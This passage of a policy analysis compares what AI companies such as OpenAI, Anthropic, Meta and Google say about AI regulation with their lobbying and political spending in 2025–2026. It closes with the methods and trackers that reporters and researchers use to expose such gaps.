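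Google wanted preemption with a light federal framework, which the House version of the moratorium lacked, so Google's stated position was narrower than the measure under debate. OpenAI's position was more ambiguous. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that proposals like the moratorium showed "how seriously Congress is taking this issue", and that OpenAI would "take direction from Congress" on how to reach a national approach. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) says the post strongly suggested that the company favoured the moratorium. That reading is fair, although Lehane avoided asking for the moratorium outright.

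OpenAI's praise for a moratorium that would have removed state rules without adding federal ones fits badly with Altman's 2023 call for a licensing agency. Comparing that praise with OpenAI's 2026 statements is less fair, because the company had changed its position by then. The comparison would become fair again if OpenAI's lobbyists asked Congress for another moratorium without federal rules.

Some critics believe the companies never stopped asking for preemption. Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026) names Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among those pushing for "blanket" preemption that would ban state AI laws. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that campaigns against the large technology companies. Its charge does not distinguish companies that want one strict federal law from companies that want no law. It also conflicts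 with Lehane's September statement that states should continue to legislate until Congress acts. A record of what OpenAI's lobbyists have asked for in private would show whether the charge is true of OpenAI.

### How a trade association fights a rule for its members

A trade association lobbies in its own name, so a member that supports a bill can praise it on its own website while its dues help pay for the campaign against it. Members that oppose the bill can avoid bad publicity by staying silent. Both can truthfully tell a reporter that they never lobbied against the bill.

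Outsiders may never learn that an association's members disagreed about a bill. If eight of ten members oppose it and two support it, the association's letter to lawmakers appears to represent all ten, unless the two supporters send their own.

New York's RAISE Act shows how much of the opposition to a bill can come from associations. Three of them opposed it in 2025:

- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Amazon, Google and Meta.
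- Tech:NYC, which represents the same three companies and Microsoft.
- The AI Alliance, which represents Meta.

Meta therefore had three associations working against the bill, Google had two and Microsoft had one. None of these companies is known to have dissented or left an association over the bill. None had endorsed it, so the associations were probably expressing their members' views. On this evidence, the companies avoided attention but did not contradict themselves.

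Anthropic did not support every state bill. It endorsed SB 53, but in the same year Jack Clark, who led its policy work, criticised the RAISE Act openly and in his own name, so Bores and his colleagues could answer him.

CCIA and TechNet, another technology association, also supported preemption in 2025. If either asked for preemption without a federal framework, Google's dues as a member helped pay for lobbying that went beyond the company's own position.

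Andreessen Horowitz backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed the RAISE Act and SB 315. The firm has itself long argued against state AI laws, so here the network's actions matched its backer's public position. But Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, so money from the same investors was supporting groups on both sides of one law. A legislator could not have determined the firm's position from the two groups' statements alone, and Andreessen Horowitz declined to comment to Transformer.

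### Illinois and California in 2026

OpenAI most clearly changed its position on a specific bill in Illinois, where it switched from supporting the liability-shield bill to supporting SB 315 within weeks of objections from its own employees. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the Illinois law with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

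A liability shield would have gone further than Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047. Anthropic wanted less enforcement before a disaster in exchange for more liability after one. A company that gets the shield gives up nothing comparable and has less reason to prevent harm. OpenAI deserves credit for abandoning the shield bill, but it had no need to support the bill, and it was calling for federal safety rules within weeks of dropping it.

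California's SB 1119, the law on children's use of chatbots that Newsom signed in September, is harder to judge because most of the bargaining was private. California calls it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. The law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including romantic role-play, material about self-harm, and manipulation that isolates users from family and friends.

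Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked with the bill's three authors. A source familiar with the talks told Forlini that there were "moments of intense negotiation" but could not say which points caused them. OpenAI said its role was to educate lawmakers about how its models work and how they differ from social media. Its spokesperson added that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

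In the letter that O'Leary sent to Newsom in August, OpenAI (2026) listed seven provisions it supported, including independent audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising. Liability was not on the list, although OpenAI praised the bill's "meaningful accountability". It also thanked lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses of memory", the feature that lets a chatbot remember earlier conversations, and looked forward to improving "key provisions" during implementation. Memory was therefore probably under negotiation, and OpenAI may ask for more changes. It still asked the governor to sign the bill, even though the bill would make it easier to sue OpenAI.

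The only concession Forlini could identify went to Anthropic, which negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. If the ban works, the exemption makes sense, because a product that children do not use does not need parental controls. But terms of service do not keep every 16-year-old out, and those who get in would have fewer legal protections than on ChatGPT. The amendment removed the core duty for one company, Anthropic, which should be willing to show how well it enforces its age limit.

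OpenAI endorsed three other California bills in September:

- SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and to meet standards of independence.
- AB 1864 makes companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards, as a safeguard against biological weapons.

All of the bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them. An endorsement at that stage is still useful, because a governor can veto a bill, as Newsom did with SB 1047. But it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's lobbyists had asked for while legislators were still writing the text.

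Meta's reported amendment to a federal bill is a plainer example of a change that would have defeated the purpose of the law. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) says that Meta tried to insert language into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry total legal immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. If that account is right, Meta could not reasonably describe the amendment as an attempt to improve the bill, because it aimed to end thousands of lawsuits already under way and so could have left families worse off than if Congress had passed nothing.

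### "Reverse federalism"

Lehane uses the term "reverse federalism" for an approach in which the requirements shared by SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would become a national baseline in practice before Congress wrote them into law. Lehane also supports the independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. OpenAI expanded its policy team as efforts to regulate AI intensified around the country, according to *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026).

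The strategy makes sense if Congress is slow, and Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way two years earlier. In an August 2024 letter, Amodei wrote that catastrophic risks might in theory be the federal government's job, but that Congress would probably not act in time. Events since Lehane's post have not proved either of them wrong. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the White House was still relying on AI developers to police themselves voluntarily, and had just created a task force to spend 120 days assessing AI's risks and opportunities.

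Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI cares less about where AI rules are written than about who writes them: "The constant is not the venue, it is who holds the pen." Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission who helps run the AI Now Institute, made a similar point in comments the institute republished. She argued that public fear of AI has made it untenable for companies to oppose all regulation, so every one of them is trying to get into "the driver's seat".

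Kak is probably right about the motive, but companies that help write rules can make them stronger as well as weaker. OpenAI's response when a state wants to go beyond the three model laws is better evidence. So far it has supported audits in Massachusetts, asked for a stricter SB 53 and accepted new liability in California. A company interested only in locking in a low standard would not have done any of this. On the other hand, Lehane wants OpenAI's preferred laws to become the pattern for everyone, and OpenAI is choosing from laws that had already survived years of industry lobbying.

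Lehane also doesn't say what would happen to state laws once Congress had acted. Congress could let states set stricter rules than the federal baseline, or forbid them to. He writes that harmonising the rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which sounds more like letting states go further. If OpenAI later lobbies for a ban on stricter state rules, reverse federalism will have been a slower route to preemption, though it would also have produced a federal safety law. For anyone who wants AI companies to have binding duties, that would still be much better than the 2025 moratorium.

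### What the federal lobbying totals can and cannot show

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

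The AI developers' lobbying has grown quickly, based on figures for individual companies. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from Issue One.

| Company | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | Nearly $6 million |
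| Google (Alphabet in 2026) | $3.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $920,000 | $1.2 million |

Researchers do not all count lobbying spending the same way, so these numbers need some care. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives Google only $3.57 million for the second quarter of 2026, so the apparent jump in the table may be mostly a difference in method. The Project On Government Oversight's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in that quarter, but Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. The totals may differ because some counts include fees that outside lobbying firms report separately.

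Federal reports name the issues and bills a lobbyist worked on, but a company does not have to say whether it was for or against them, so even a perfect total would not show which side it took. Google's $3.4 million in late 2025 paid for lobbying on at least a dozen federal AI and children's online safety bills, along with all its other lobbying. The Next Web found that the large technology companies' common causes in the second quarter of 2026 were trade, China, taxes and export controls. Anthropic's lobbying subjects in that quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

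Anthropic has backed state safety laws and opposed preemption, and it outspent OpenAI on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The article that quotes him also notes that some companies favour more oversight. His broader point about the imbalance between corporate and public influence may still hold, since Meta alone spent almost twice as much in the second quarter as Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

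The federal totals also exclude most of the lobbying in this history. SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and SB 1119 were state bills, and the AI Act was European, so reports filed in Washington do not include what companies and their associations spent on them in Sacramento, Albany, Springfield and Brussels. TechNet reported only $440,000 of federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, less than a tenth of Meta's spending, but that figure excludes TechNet's work in state capitals.

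## Gifts from company funds: Anthropic, Meta and others compared

When asked about Leading the Future, OpenAI said that Brockman had spent his own money. Anthropic and Meta, by contrast, made their largest political gifts from company funds. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Meta put $65 million into super PACs on the opposing side, which help elect politicians friendly to the technology industry. It later got $25 million back, so its net contribution was also $40 million.

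### Anthropic's $40 million

Two former members of Congress launched Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit with three affiliated super PACs, which Citation Needed's *Public First* lists as Public First (the lead committee), Jobs and Democracy PAC (which supports Democrats), and Defending Our Values (which supports Republicans).

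Anthropic announced its first gift of $20 million on 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the group would push for transparency from frontier AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group would also support a federal framework and oppose preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in support, "bringing our total support to $40 million". Transformer's *Anthropic*, a tracker page built on federal election data, shows the same total in two payments, while Citation Needed shows only the first $20 million. Anthropic's employees have given another $5.29 million to AI-related groups and candidates, so any total above $40 million probably mixes company money with personal money.

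The July statement added that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The February statement had not mentioned this condition, and journalists assumed the opposite, as in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the network's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores.

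*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) mentioned the condition on 9 July, so Anthropic did not invent it for the second announcement. The only evidence that it applied from the start is the company's word. Anthropic could easily have mentioned it in February, and leaving it out let people believe that the company was paying to elect its allies.

Four days before the second gift, Public First Action launched a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic's restricted money could still pay for this sort of political work, because it tries to change opinions on a policy without asking anyone to vote for a candidate.

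### Amodei's own gift

Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May 2026, which could spend the money on elections. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* mentions only smaller earlier political gifts from him, such as $5,000 to a Biden fund in 2020. Five other Anthropic employees together gave the super PAC about $2.15 million in June.

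Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the committee raised about $3.4 million that quarter and sent $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm. Anthropic's chief executive and staff had therefore supplied more than nine-tenths of the committee's income. Citation Needed's figures show that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than four-fifths of its money supporting Bores.

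So Anthropic can say that its own money doesn't go toward elections, even though its chief executive's does. OpenAI makes the same distinction between itself and Brockman, and the same rule has to apply to both companies. Amodei's gift was personal, so it should be compared first with what he has said. It was also much smaller than the Brockmans' $25 million, and it went to a network that Anthropic openly supports, so Anthropic has less reason to distance itself from the gift.

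His gift is fairly consistent with what he has said. Five weeks after making it, he called for the federal government to have the power to block dangerous models, and the super PAC was spending money to help a candidate who had written an AI safety law, the RAISE Act. However, Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief at the time, had criticised that law in 2025, though a donor may support a candidate without liking everything in his bill.

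### Whether the money matches Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action match its stated position on regulation, since both oppose preemption without strong federal rules. In July the company went further and said that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should "ultimately have a way to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic announced the gifts itself and made them in the same year as these statements.

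The priorities that Anthropic listed when it made the first gift do not include a pause or limits on the rate of AI progress. Its gifts are evidence that it wants AI laws, but little evidence of how much it wants AI development to slow.

Anthropic's words conflict more sharply with its business plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's investor prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Yet Amodei has asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Doing both is consistent with his view that companies can slow down only together. The conflict is not a position gap, since it involves no political money, but it is a good reason to watch how hard Anthropic lobbies for those limits.

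Such lobbying had begun by October. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model if there was an imminent risk that it would kill more than 50 people. Lansing takes this as a sign that Anthropic wants to keep regulation in its own hands. The draft does contain the blocking power that Anthropic had publicly requested, although "imminent" is a stricter condition than the "serious risk" in the July statement. If officials had to wait until a disaster was imminent, they might act too late to do much good.

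### The recipient does not name its donors

Anthropic asks AI companies to be open with the public, yet it funds Public First Action, which can keep its donors secret. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, so most of the money came from other donors.

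Donor information is also incomplete for the super PACs. By Citation Needed's totals, the three committees raised $12.9 million and spent $23.3 million. The donor figures may be older than the spending figures, but if the nonprofit supplied the difference, the public can't tell whose money it was.

Anthropic replies that it disclosed both of its gifts voluntarily. Its own giving therefore passes the visibility test, but its disclosures don't help voters find out who else funds Public First Action. Anthropic had enough influence over the group to attach a condition about elections, so it could also have asked the group to publish its large donors.

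### Regulation could hurt smaller rivals

David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through a strategy "based on fear-mongering", as Pigman quotes him in *AI’s bitter rivalry heads to Washington*. The economic argument behind the charge is that safety tests, outside evaluations and a security programme cost money before a company has sold anything. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and can easily pay for them. A start-up may not be able to, and might sell itself to a larger company or never try to build a frontier model.

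Some critics also accuse Anthropic of using regulation to hinder competitors, and call Amodei a hypocrite for warning about AI while improving it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*. The researcher Molly White told NPR, in a report carried by WYSU (2026), that the fight between the two political networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

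Anthropic answers that transparency rules should cover only companies developing the most powerful models, which would spare most start-ups. It says good rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. In its prospectus, it also warns investors that the regulation it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Lawyers fill that part of a prospectus with everything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic expects to lose, but it does suggest the company isn't confident that the rules would mostly hurt others.

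The exemption for small companies addresses much of the objection, but it doesn't help a challenger that is about to reach the frontier and would take on all the duties at once. Some of Anthropic's other requests serve its business more directly. In July it asked for measures against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic presented the measures as a way to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. They may well do that, but they would also protect Anthropic's product from cheaper copies.

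None of this shows a mismatch between what a company says and what it funds. A company that calls for regulation and funds efforts to pass it is consistent, even if it expects to profit. The objection is about whether the rules would be good, and legislators can judge that from the text of a bill.

### A restricted gift can free other money

Suppose a nonprofit has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million of it on education and $40 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can spend the gift on education and move the $20 million it had set aside for that work to elections. The company's money would still pay only for education, but the nonprofit's election spending would rise from $40 million to $60 million.

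Public First Action could do this because the restriction did not cover the $60 million or more that other donors had given by June. Citation Needed lists a $1 million transfer from the nonprofit to its super PAC network on 24 February, twelve days after Anthropic announced its first gift. The network's committees have backed candidates including Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma.

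Tax law may add to the effect, because it bars the group from making campaigning its primary activity. If the tax authorities judge this by spending, every extra dollar the group spends on education lets it spend more on elections without breaking the rule.

The best reply is that a restricted gift frees money for other uses only if the group would have paid for the restricted work anyway. Without Anthropic, Public First Action might have run a smaller education programme and spent just as much on candidates. Its internal budgets from before and after the gifts would show whether that is the case. The July statement does not explain how the group keeps the money separate or who checks that it does.

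This objection weakens Anthropic's suggestion that it has stayed out of elections. It gives less support to the claim that the company's spending conflicts with its public statements, because the freed money would go to candidates who favour the safeguards Anthropic asks for.

In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve. The fund is an ordinary company, not a charity, so it can spend more freely, but Anthropic said that none of the fund's equity would go to lobbying or political giving. This promise does not cover the rest of Anthropic's money, so a third gift to Public First Action would not break it.

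### Meta's super PACs

In September 2025, Meta announced the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC to help elect state candidates from both parties. Republican strategist Brian Baker and a Democratic consulting firm run it. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the company would spend "tens of millions" to fend off poorly crafted state bills (*Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, 2025).

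Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to Quartz. Meta told CIO Dive that legislators had introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025. Meta objected to state AI rules in general, and its launch statement did not single out any one law.

*Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that Meta committed $65 million across four super PACs, with $45 million going to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a group in California. The committees supported Democrats and Republicans in primaries, particularly in states considering AI legislation or a moratorium on data centres. The California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

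In July and August 2026 the American Technology Excellence Project refunded Meta $22 million, and the California group refunded $3 million. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. The White House agreement did not cause the refunds, because Mark Zuckerberg signed it later, on 29 September. By that summer public anger had made AI money a liability for candidates, which is a more likely reason than a change in Meta's views on regulation.

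Meta passes the actor and visibility tests more clearly than most donors. It paid from its own accounts, identified the super PAC as its own project and had a vice president explain it. The refunds were less visible. The state committees are also easy to miss, because Transformer's *Meta* covers federal election data and lists only about $202,000 in gifts from employees. The two largest employee gifts, of $50,000 each, went to the committees affiliated with Public First Action.

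Meta's public statements are also consistent with its spending. Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown in September, and the company supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Its chief scientist signed the July staff statement on pacing, but one employee's signature did not commit the company the way Anthropic's and OpenAI's endorsements committed them. The White House agreement asked companies to police themselves, which a company that opposes state regulation can readily accept.

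Rice's explanation is weakened by its timing, since he said state lawmakers were "uniquely positioned to ensure that America remains a global technology leader" a few months after Meta had backed a plan to stop them from enforcing AI laws. The complaint about a patchwork does not fully explain the spending either. If fifty states passed the same strict law, there would be no patchwork, but it is hard to imagine Meta paying to elect the people who wrote it. Still, the explanation is a politer description of a position Meta holds openly, as the company has opposed most AI regulation and paid to prevent it.

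### Google, Microsoft and Musk

Google has also given company money. Michigan Public reported that Google and Meta both support another super PAC, which focuses on races for California's legislature. Transformer, using federal data, lists about $274,000 in gifts from Google's employees and none from the company, but that data would not include a gift to a state committee.

Google's position is also less clear than Meta's. The company wanted preemption with a light federal framework, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said in January that a slower pace would be safer. Helping to elect California legislators does not conflict with supporting an industry-wide slowdown. To identify a conflict, one would have to know what the committee's candidates promised to do about AI.

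Some company gifts are not tied to any AI policy. Microsoft gave $750,000 to President Trump's inauguration, and Google and Meta gave $1 million each, according to the Brennan Center. Meta later contributed $5 million to Trump's White House ballroom, Anastasakos reports. Such gifts may buy access to a president who decides how the government treats AI companies. But outsiders cannot tell which rule the money was for, so the policy test gives no result.

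Elon Musk personally signed the 2023 pause letter, supported California's SB 1047 and backed Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026. But SpaceX, which the Campaign Legal Center says now owns his AI company xAI, did not endorse the July staff statement. A personal gift from Musk to a political party would be weak evidence of his views on AI policy, because both parties contain supporters and opponents of regulation.

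A lawsuit can be more revealing than a donation, because an AI company that sues to overturn a state law acts in its own name and has to tell the court which duties it objects to. If xAI challenged a rule about disclosing training data, that would not contradict Musk's support for a coordinated slowdown, but an attempt to strike down safety duties like those in SB 1047, which he endorsed, would be much harder to reconcile with what he has said.

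### The gifts side by side

The table compares the company gifts with the main personal ones. "Absent" means the money supports what the payer says in public, whether or not the policy is good.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | What the recipient works for | Payer's public position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | AI safeguards, and no preemption without stronger federal rules | The same, plus coordinated pacing | Absent |
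| Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1 million | Electing candidates who favour AI safeguards | Binding federal rules and pacing | Absent |
| Meta | American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million, less $22 million refunded | Electing state candidates friendly to the technology industry | Against a patchwork of state AI laws and a coordinated slowdown | Absent |
| Meta | Its California group | $20 million, less $3 million refunded | The same, in California | The same | Absent |
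| Google | A California super PAC that Meta also supports | Amount unclear | Influencing races for the state legislature | Preemption with a light federal framework | Undecided |
| OpenAI | Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition | Up to $10 million pledged | Child safety rules for chatbots | In favour of those rules | Absent, but early emails obscured who was paying |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Preemption, and electing opponents of strict AI rules | Greg Brockman says he is not against regulation, and signed the White House agreement | Partial |
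| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Leading the Future | $50 million | The same | Against state AI laws | Absent |

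## How reporters and researchers find these gaps

Anthropic and Meta announced their political donations themselves. Most of the other evidence became public because someone read a form, requested a document, kept an email or leaked a message. The table compares eight methods and shows how long each took in one case.

| Method | Who can use it | Delay in one case | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
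| Campaign finance filings | Anyone | 140 days for the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future | Who gave, how much and when |
| Federal lobbying reports | Anyone | Three weeks after the quarter ended, for Anthropic's spring 2026 lobbying | How much a company spent, on which topics, and which offices it contacted |
| State ballot-committee registrations | Anyone | 83 days for OpenAI's child safety coalition | Who set up a committee |
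| Freedom-of-information requests | Anyone who can wait | About nine months for OpenAI's EU white paper | What a company asked officials to change |
| Messages from political operatives | The reporter who receives them | About a month for Nathan Leamer's texts | What the sender wrote |
| People approached to take part | Those who got the offer | A few weeks for the fake reporter's email to Nathan Calvin | That somebody made the offer, and its terms |
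| Tracing anonymous accounts and vendors | Anyone with the skill and time | More than six weeks for the John Doomer account | Who probably ran the account |
| Leaked staff discussions | Insiders and the reporters they choose | 111 days for Greg Brockman's Slack message | What a leader told staff |

### Public records

Campaign finance filings are the best evidence of who paid, but they are easy to misread. The contributions listed in Leading the Future's January 2026 filing add up to $75.1 million, but the committee received $50.1 million. The filing lists Andreessen Horowitz's $25 million twice. Text copied from the filing gives the date of the Brockmans' gift as 20251209, which looks like 9 December but means 12 September.

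Federal filings also cover only part of a network. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $49.6 million in the federal filings. The other $20 million or so was presumably with Build American AI or with state committees. A federal filing can show where to look next. Axios reported that Leading the Future sent $3 million to a state committee in Florida in early 2026, so a researcher would have to follow that money in Florida's records.

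Lobbying reports appear within weeks, but a rise in spending may have little to do with safety laws. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments in spring 2026. Commerce had imposed export controls in June that forced the company's models offline, which probably explains some of those meetings.

Searching lobbying reports by topic causes other problems. One issue became important for AI only in mid-2025, and in *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier found that nearly all the earlier filings on it came from disputes about financial institutions. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, so a lobbyist for self-driving lorries counts the same as one trying to stop a safety bill.

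A state ballot-committee registration can reveal a sponsor before the committee has done anything, but only if somebody thinks to look it up. It doesn't show what the committee tells the groups it recruits, so the San Francisco Standard also needed the recruiting emails to establish that OpenAI's coalition had left the company's name out.

Freedom-of-information requests can uncover the exact wording a company wanted in a law. They cover only documents that officials hold, so they miss phone calls. The US Freedom of Information Act also does not apply to Congress. Requests can also be too slow to affect a vote. TIME published the changes OpenAI had requested to the EU AI Act after the European Parliament had approved its text.

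### Messages, offers and leaks

Private messages can reveal a payer that no public filing would, but the sender may be careless, misinformed or boasting. Transformer published Leamer's texts alongside the denials from OpenAI and Leading the Future so readers could weigh both.

People who receive an offer can show what a campaign wanted from them and what it would pay, as Taylor Lorenz did with the influencer campaign. But most of those who come forward refused the offer. Influencers who took $5,000 for a video have good reason to keep quiet, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to a campaign's size. Recipients also usually deal with an agency and may never learn who the client is.

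Reporters and researchers use technical clues and business ties to trace who is behind an operation, as Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project did with the fake news site. These clues can point to a likely operator but rarely prove who paid. Leading the Future's admission about its vendor was much stronger evidence, but the group made it only after Johnston published.

Leaks preserve a speaker's exact words. According to Stan, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message that The New York Times obtained that he felt "terrible" about how Leading the Future was reflecting on the company. But a leaker chooses what to pass on, and one message may leave out the surrounding conversation.

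### The Brockmans' gift, date by date

| Date | What happened | What voters and legislators could know |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Fortune names Brockman as a backer of Leading the Future | He supports the group, but not how much he will give |
| 12 September 2025 | The Brockmans' $25 million arrives | Nothing new |
| 17 November 2025 | The group names Alex Bores as its first target | A group that Brockman backs opposes the author of an AI safety law |
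| 30 January 2026 | The group files its first donor report | The amount and date of the gift |
| Mid-April 2026 | The group files its first-quarter report | A second $25 million, promised for that quarter, has not arrived |
| June 2026 | Brockman tells staff he has no plans to give more, and Bores loses his primary | The first gift, but not Brockman's decision to stop |
| 29 September 2026 | Brockman signs the safety agreement with President Trump | Both his gift and his signature |
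| 21 October 2026 | Reuters reports the conflict between them | The comparison itself, 13 days before the general election |

Rozen's Reuters article appeared 404 days after the gift. Slow disclosure explains only the first 140 days of that delay. The gift was then on the public record for 242 days before Brockman signed the agreement, and the article came out 22 days after he signed. A reporter could have written a similar article in June, when OpenAI published its plan for federal safety rules, but it would have compared Brockman's money with his company's words rather than with an agreement he had signed himself.

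The first 140 days may have mattered to legislators. NOTUS reported that attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws failed twice in 2025. The first failed before Leading the Future existed, and the second failed before members could see how much Brockman had given. They could have known that he supported the group, because Fortune had reported it 17 days before his money arrived. Disclosure was faster in the election year. Axios had reported on the super PACs' second-quarter filings by 17 July, so a gift made at the end of June would have become public in less than three weeks.

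Reporters can also overlook promised money that doesn't arrive. Leading the Future told The New York Times in February that the Brockmans' second $25 million would come in the first quarter, according to Stan. Anyone could have looked for it in the April and July filings. On 30 September, after obtaining the Slack message, The Times reported that the couple had backed out.

### Trackers of money and positions

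Several websites now collect these records. Citation Needed uses federal filings, transfer records and news reports to identify committees that share staff, donors and goals, which makes it easier to follow money between them. According to Common Dreams, AI Money Watch, a site by the progressive group Demand Progress, tracks only Leading the Future, so it would not show the money Anthropic's employees gave to the other side.

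The Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026) lists 17 political committees and gives each one's "stance" on AI regulation, based on what the committee says about itself. These self-descriptions are a poor way to find position gaps, because a group that calls for a national framework while funding opponents of regulation would appear as a supporter of the framework.

AI Lab Watch, a site by Zach Stein-Perlman, records what each AI company said about particular bills and links to the original documents. Readers can use it to check whether a company that praised regulation had opposed a specific law. But the site's latest update was on 15 September 2025, three days after the Brockmans' gift. The Midas Project investigates individual cases. Its work on the fake news site and the anonymous accounts produced evidence that others could check, but no scores for comparing companies.

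The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One indicator covers a company's engagement with AI safety laws. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts, who assigned a letter grade for each area and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

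Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in its area. If the experts had weighted all ten equally, a company's whole record on AI laws would have made up one-sixtieth of its overall grade, so the Index is not much use for ranking companies by their lobbying. The Index is more direct in its written findings, where it advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments. The institute admits it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

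### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

The think tank InfluenceMap has compared companies' climate statements with their lobbying since 2015. By September 2024 it covered about 600 companies and 300 trade associations. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* and InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* explain the process:

1. Researchers collect public evidence, including websites, chief executives' speeches, news reports and letters that officials release under freedom-of-information laws.
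2. They sort each item under one of 13 questions, such as whether the company supports a carbon tax.
3. They compare the item with an outside benchmark and score it from +2 for strong support to −2 for opposition.
4. They combine the items into a company score from 0 to 100. Recent evidence counts most, and anything older than five years drops out.
5. They score the company's trade associations in the same way, giving more weight to an association if the company sits on its board. The two scores together produce a grade from A+ to F.

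The questions separate general principles from particular policies. A company that says the world needs climate regulation but fights every carbon tax would score well on principles and badly on policies. The think tank also measures how actively a company lobbies, whichever side it takes, and gives no position score to a company that hardly lobbies.

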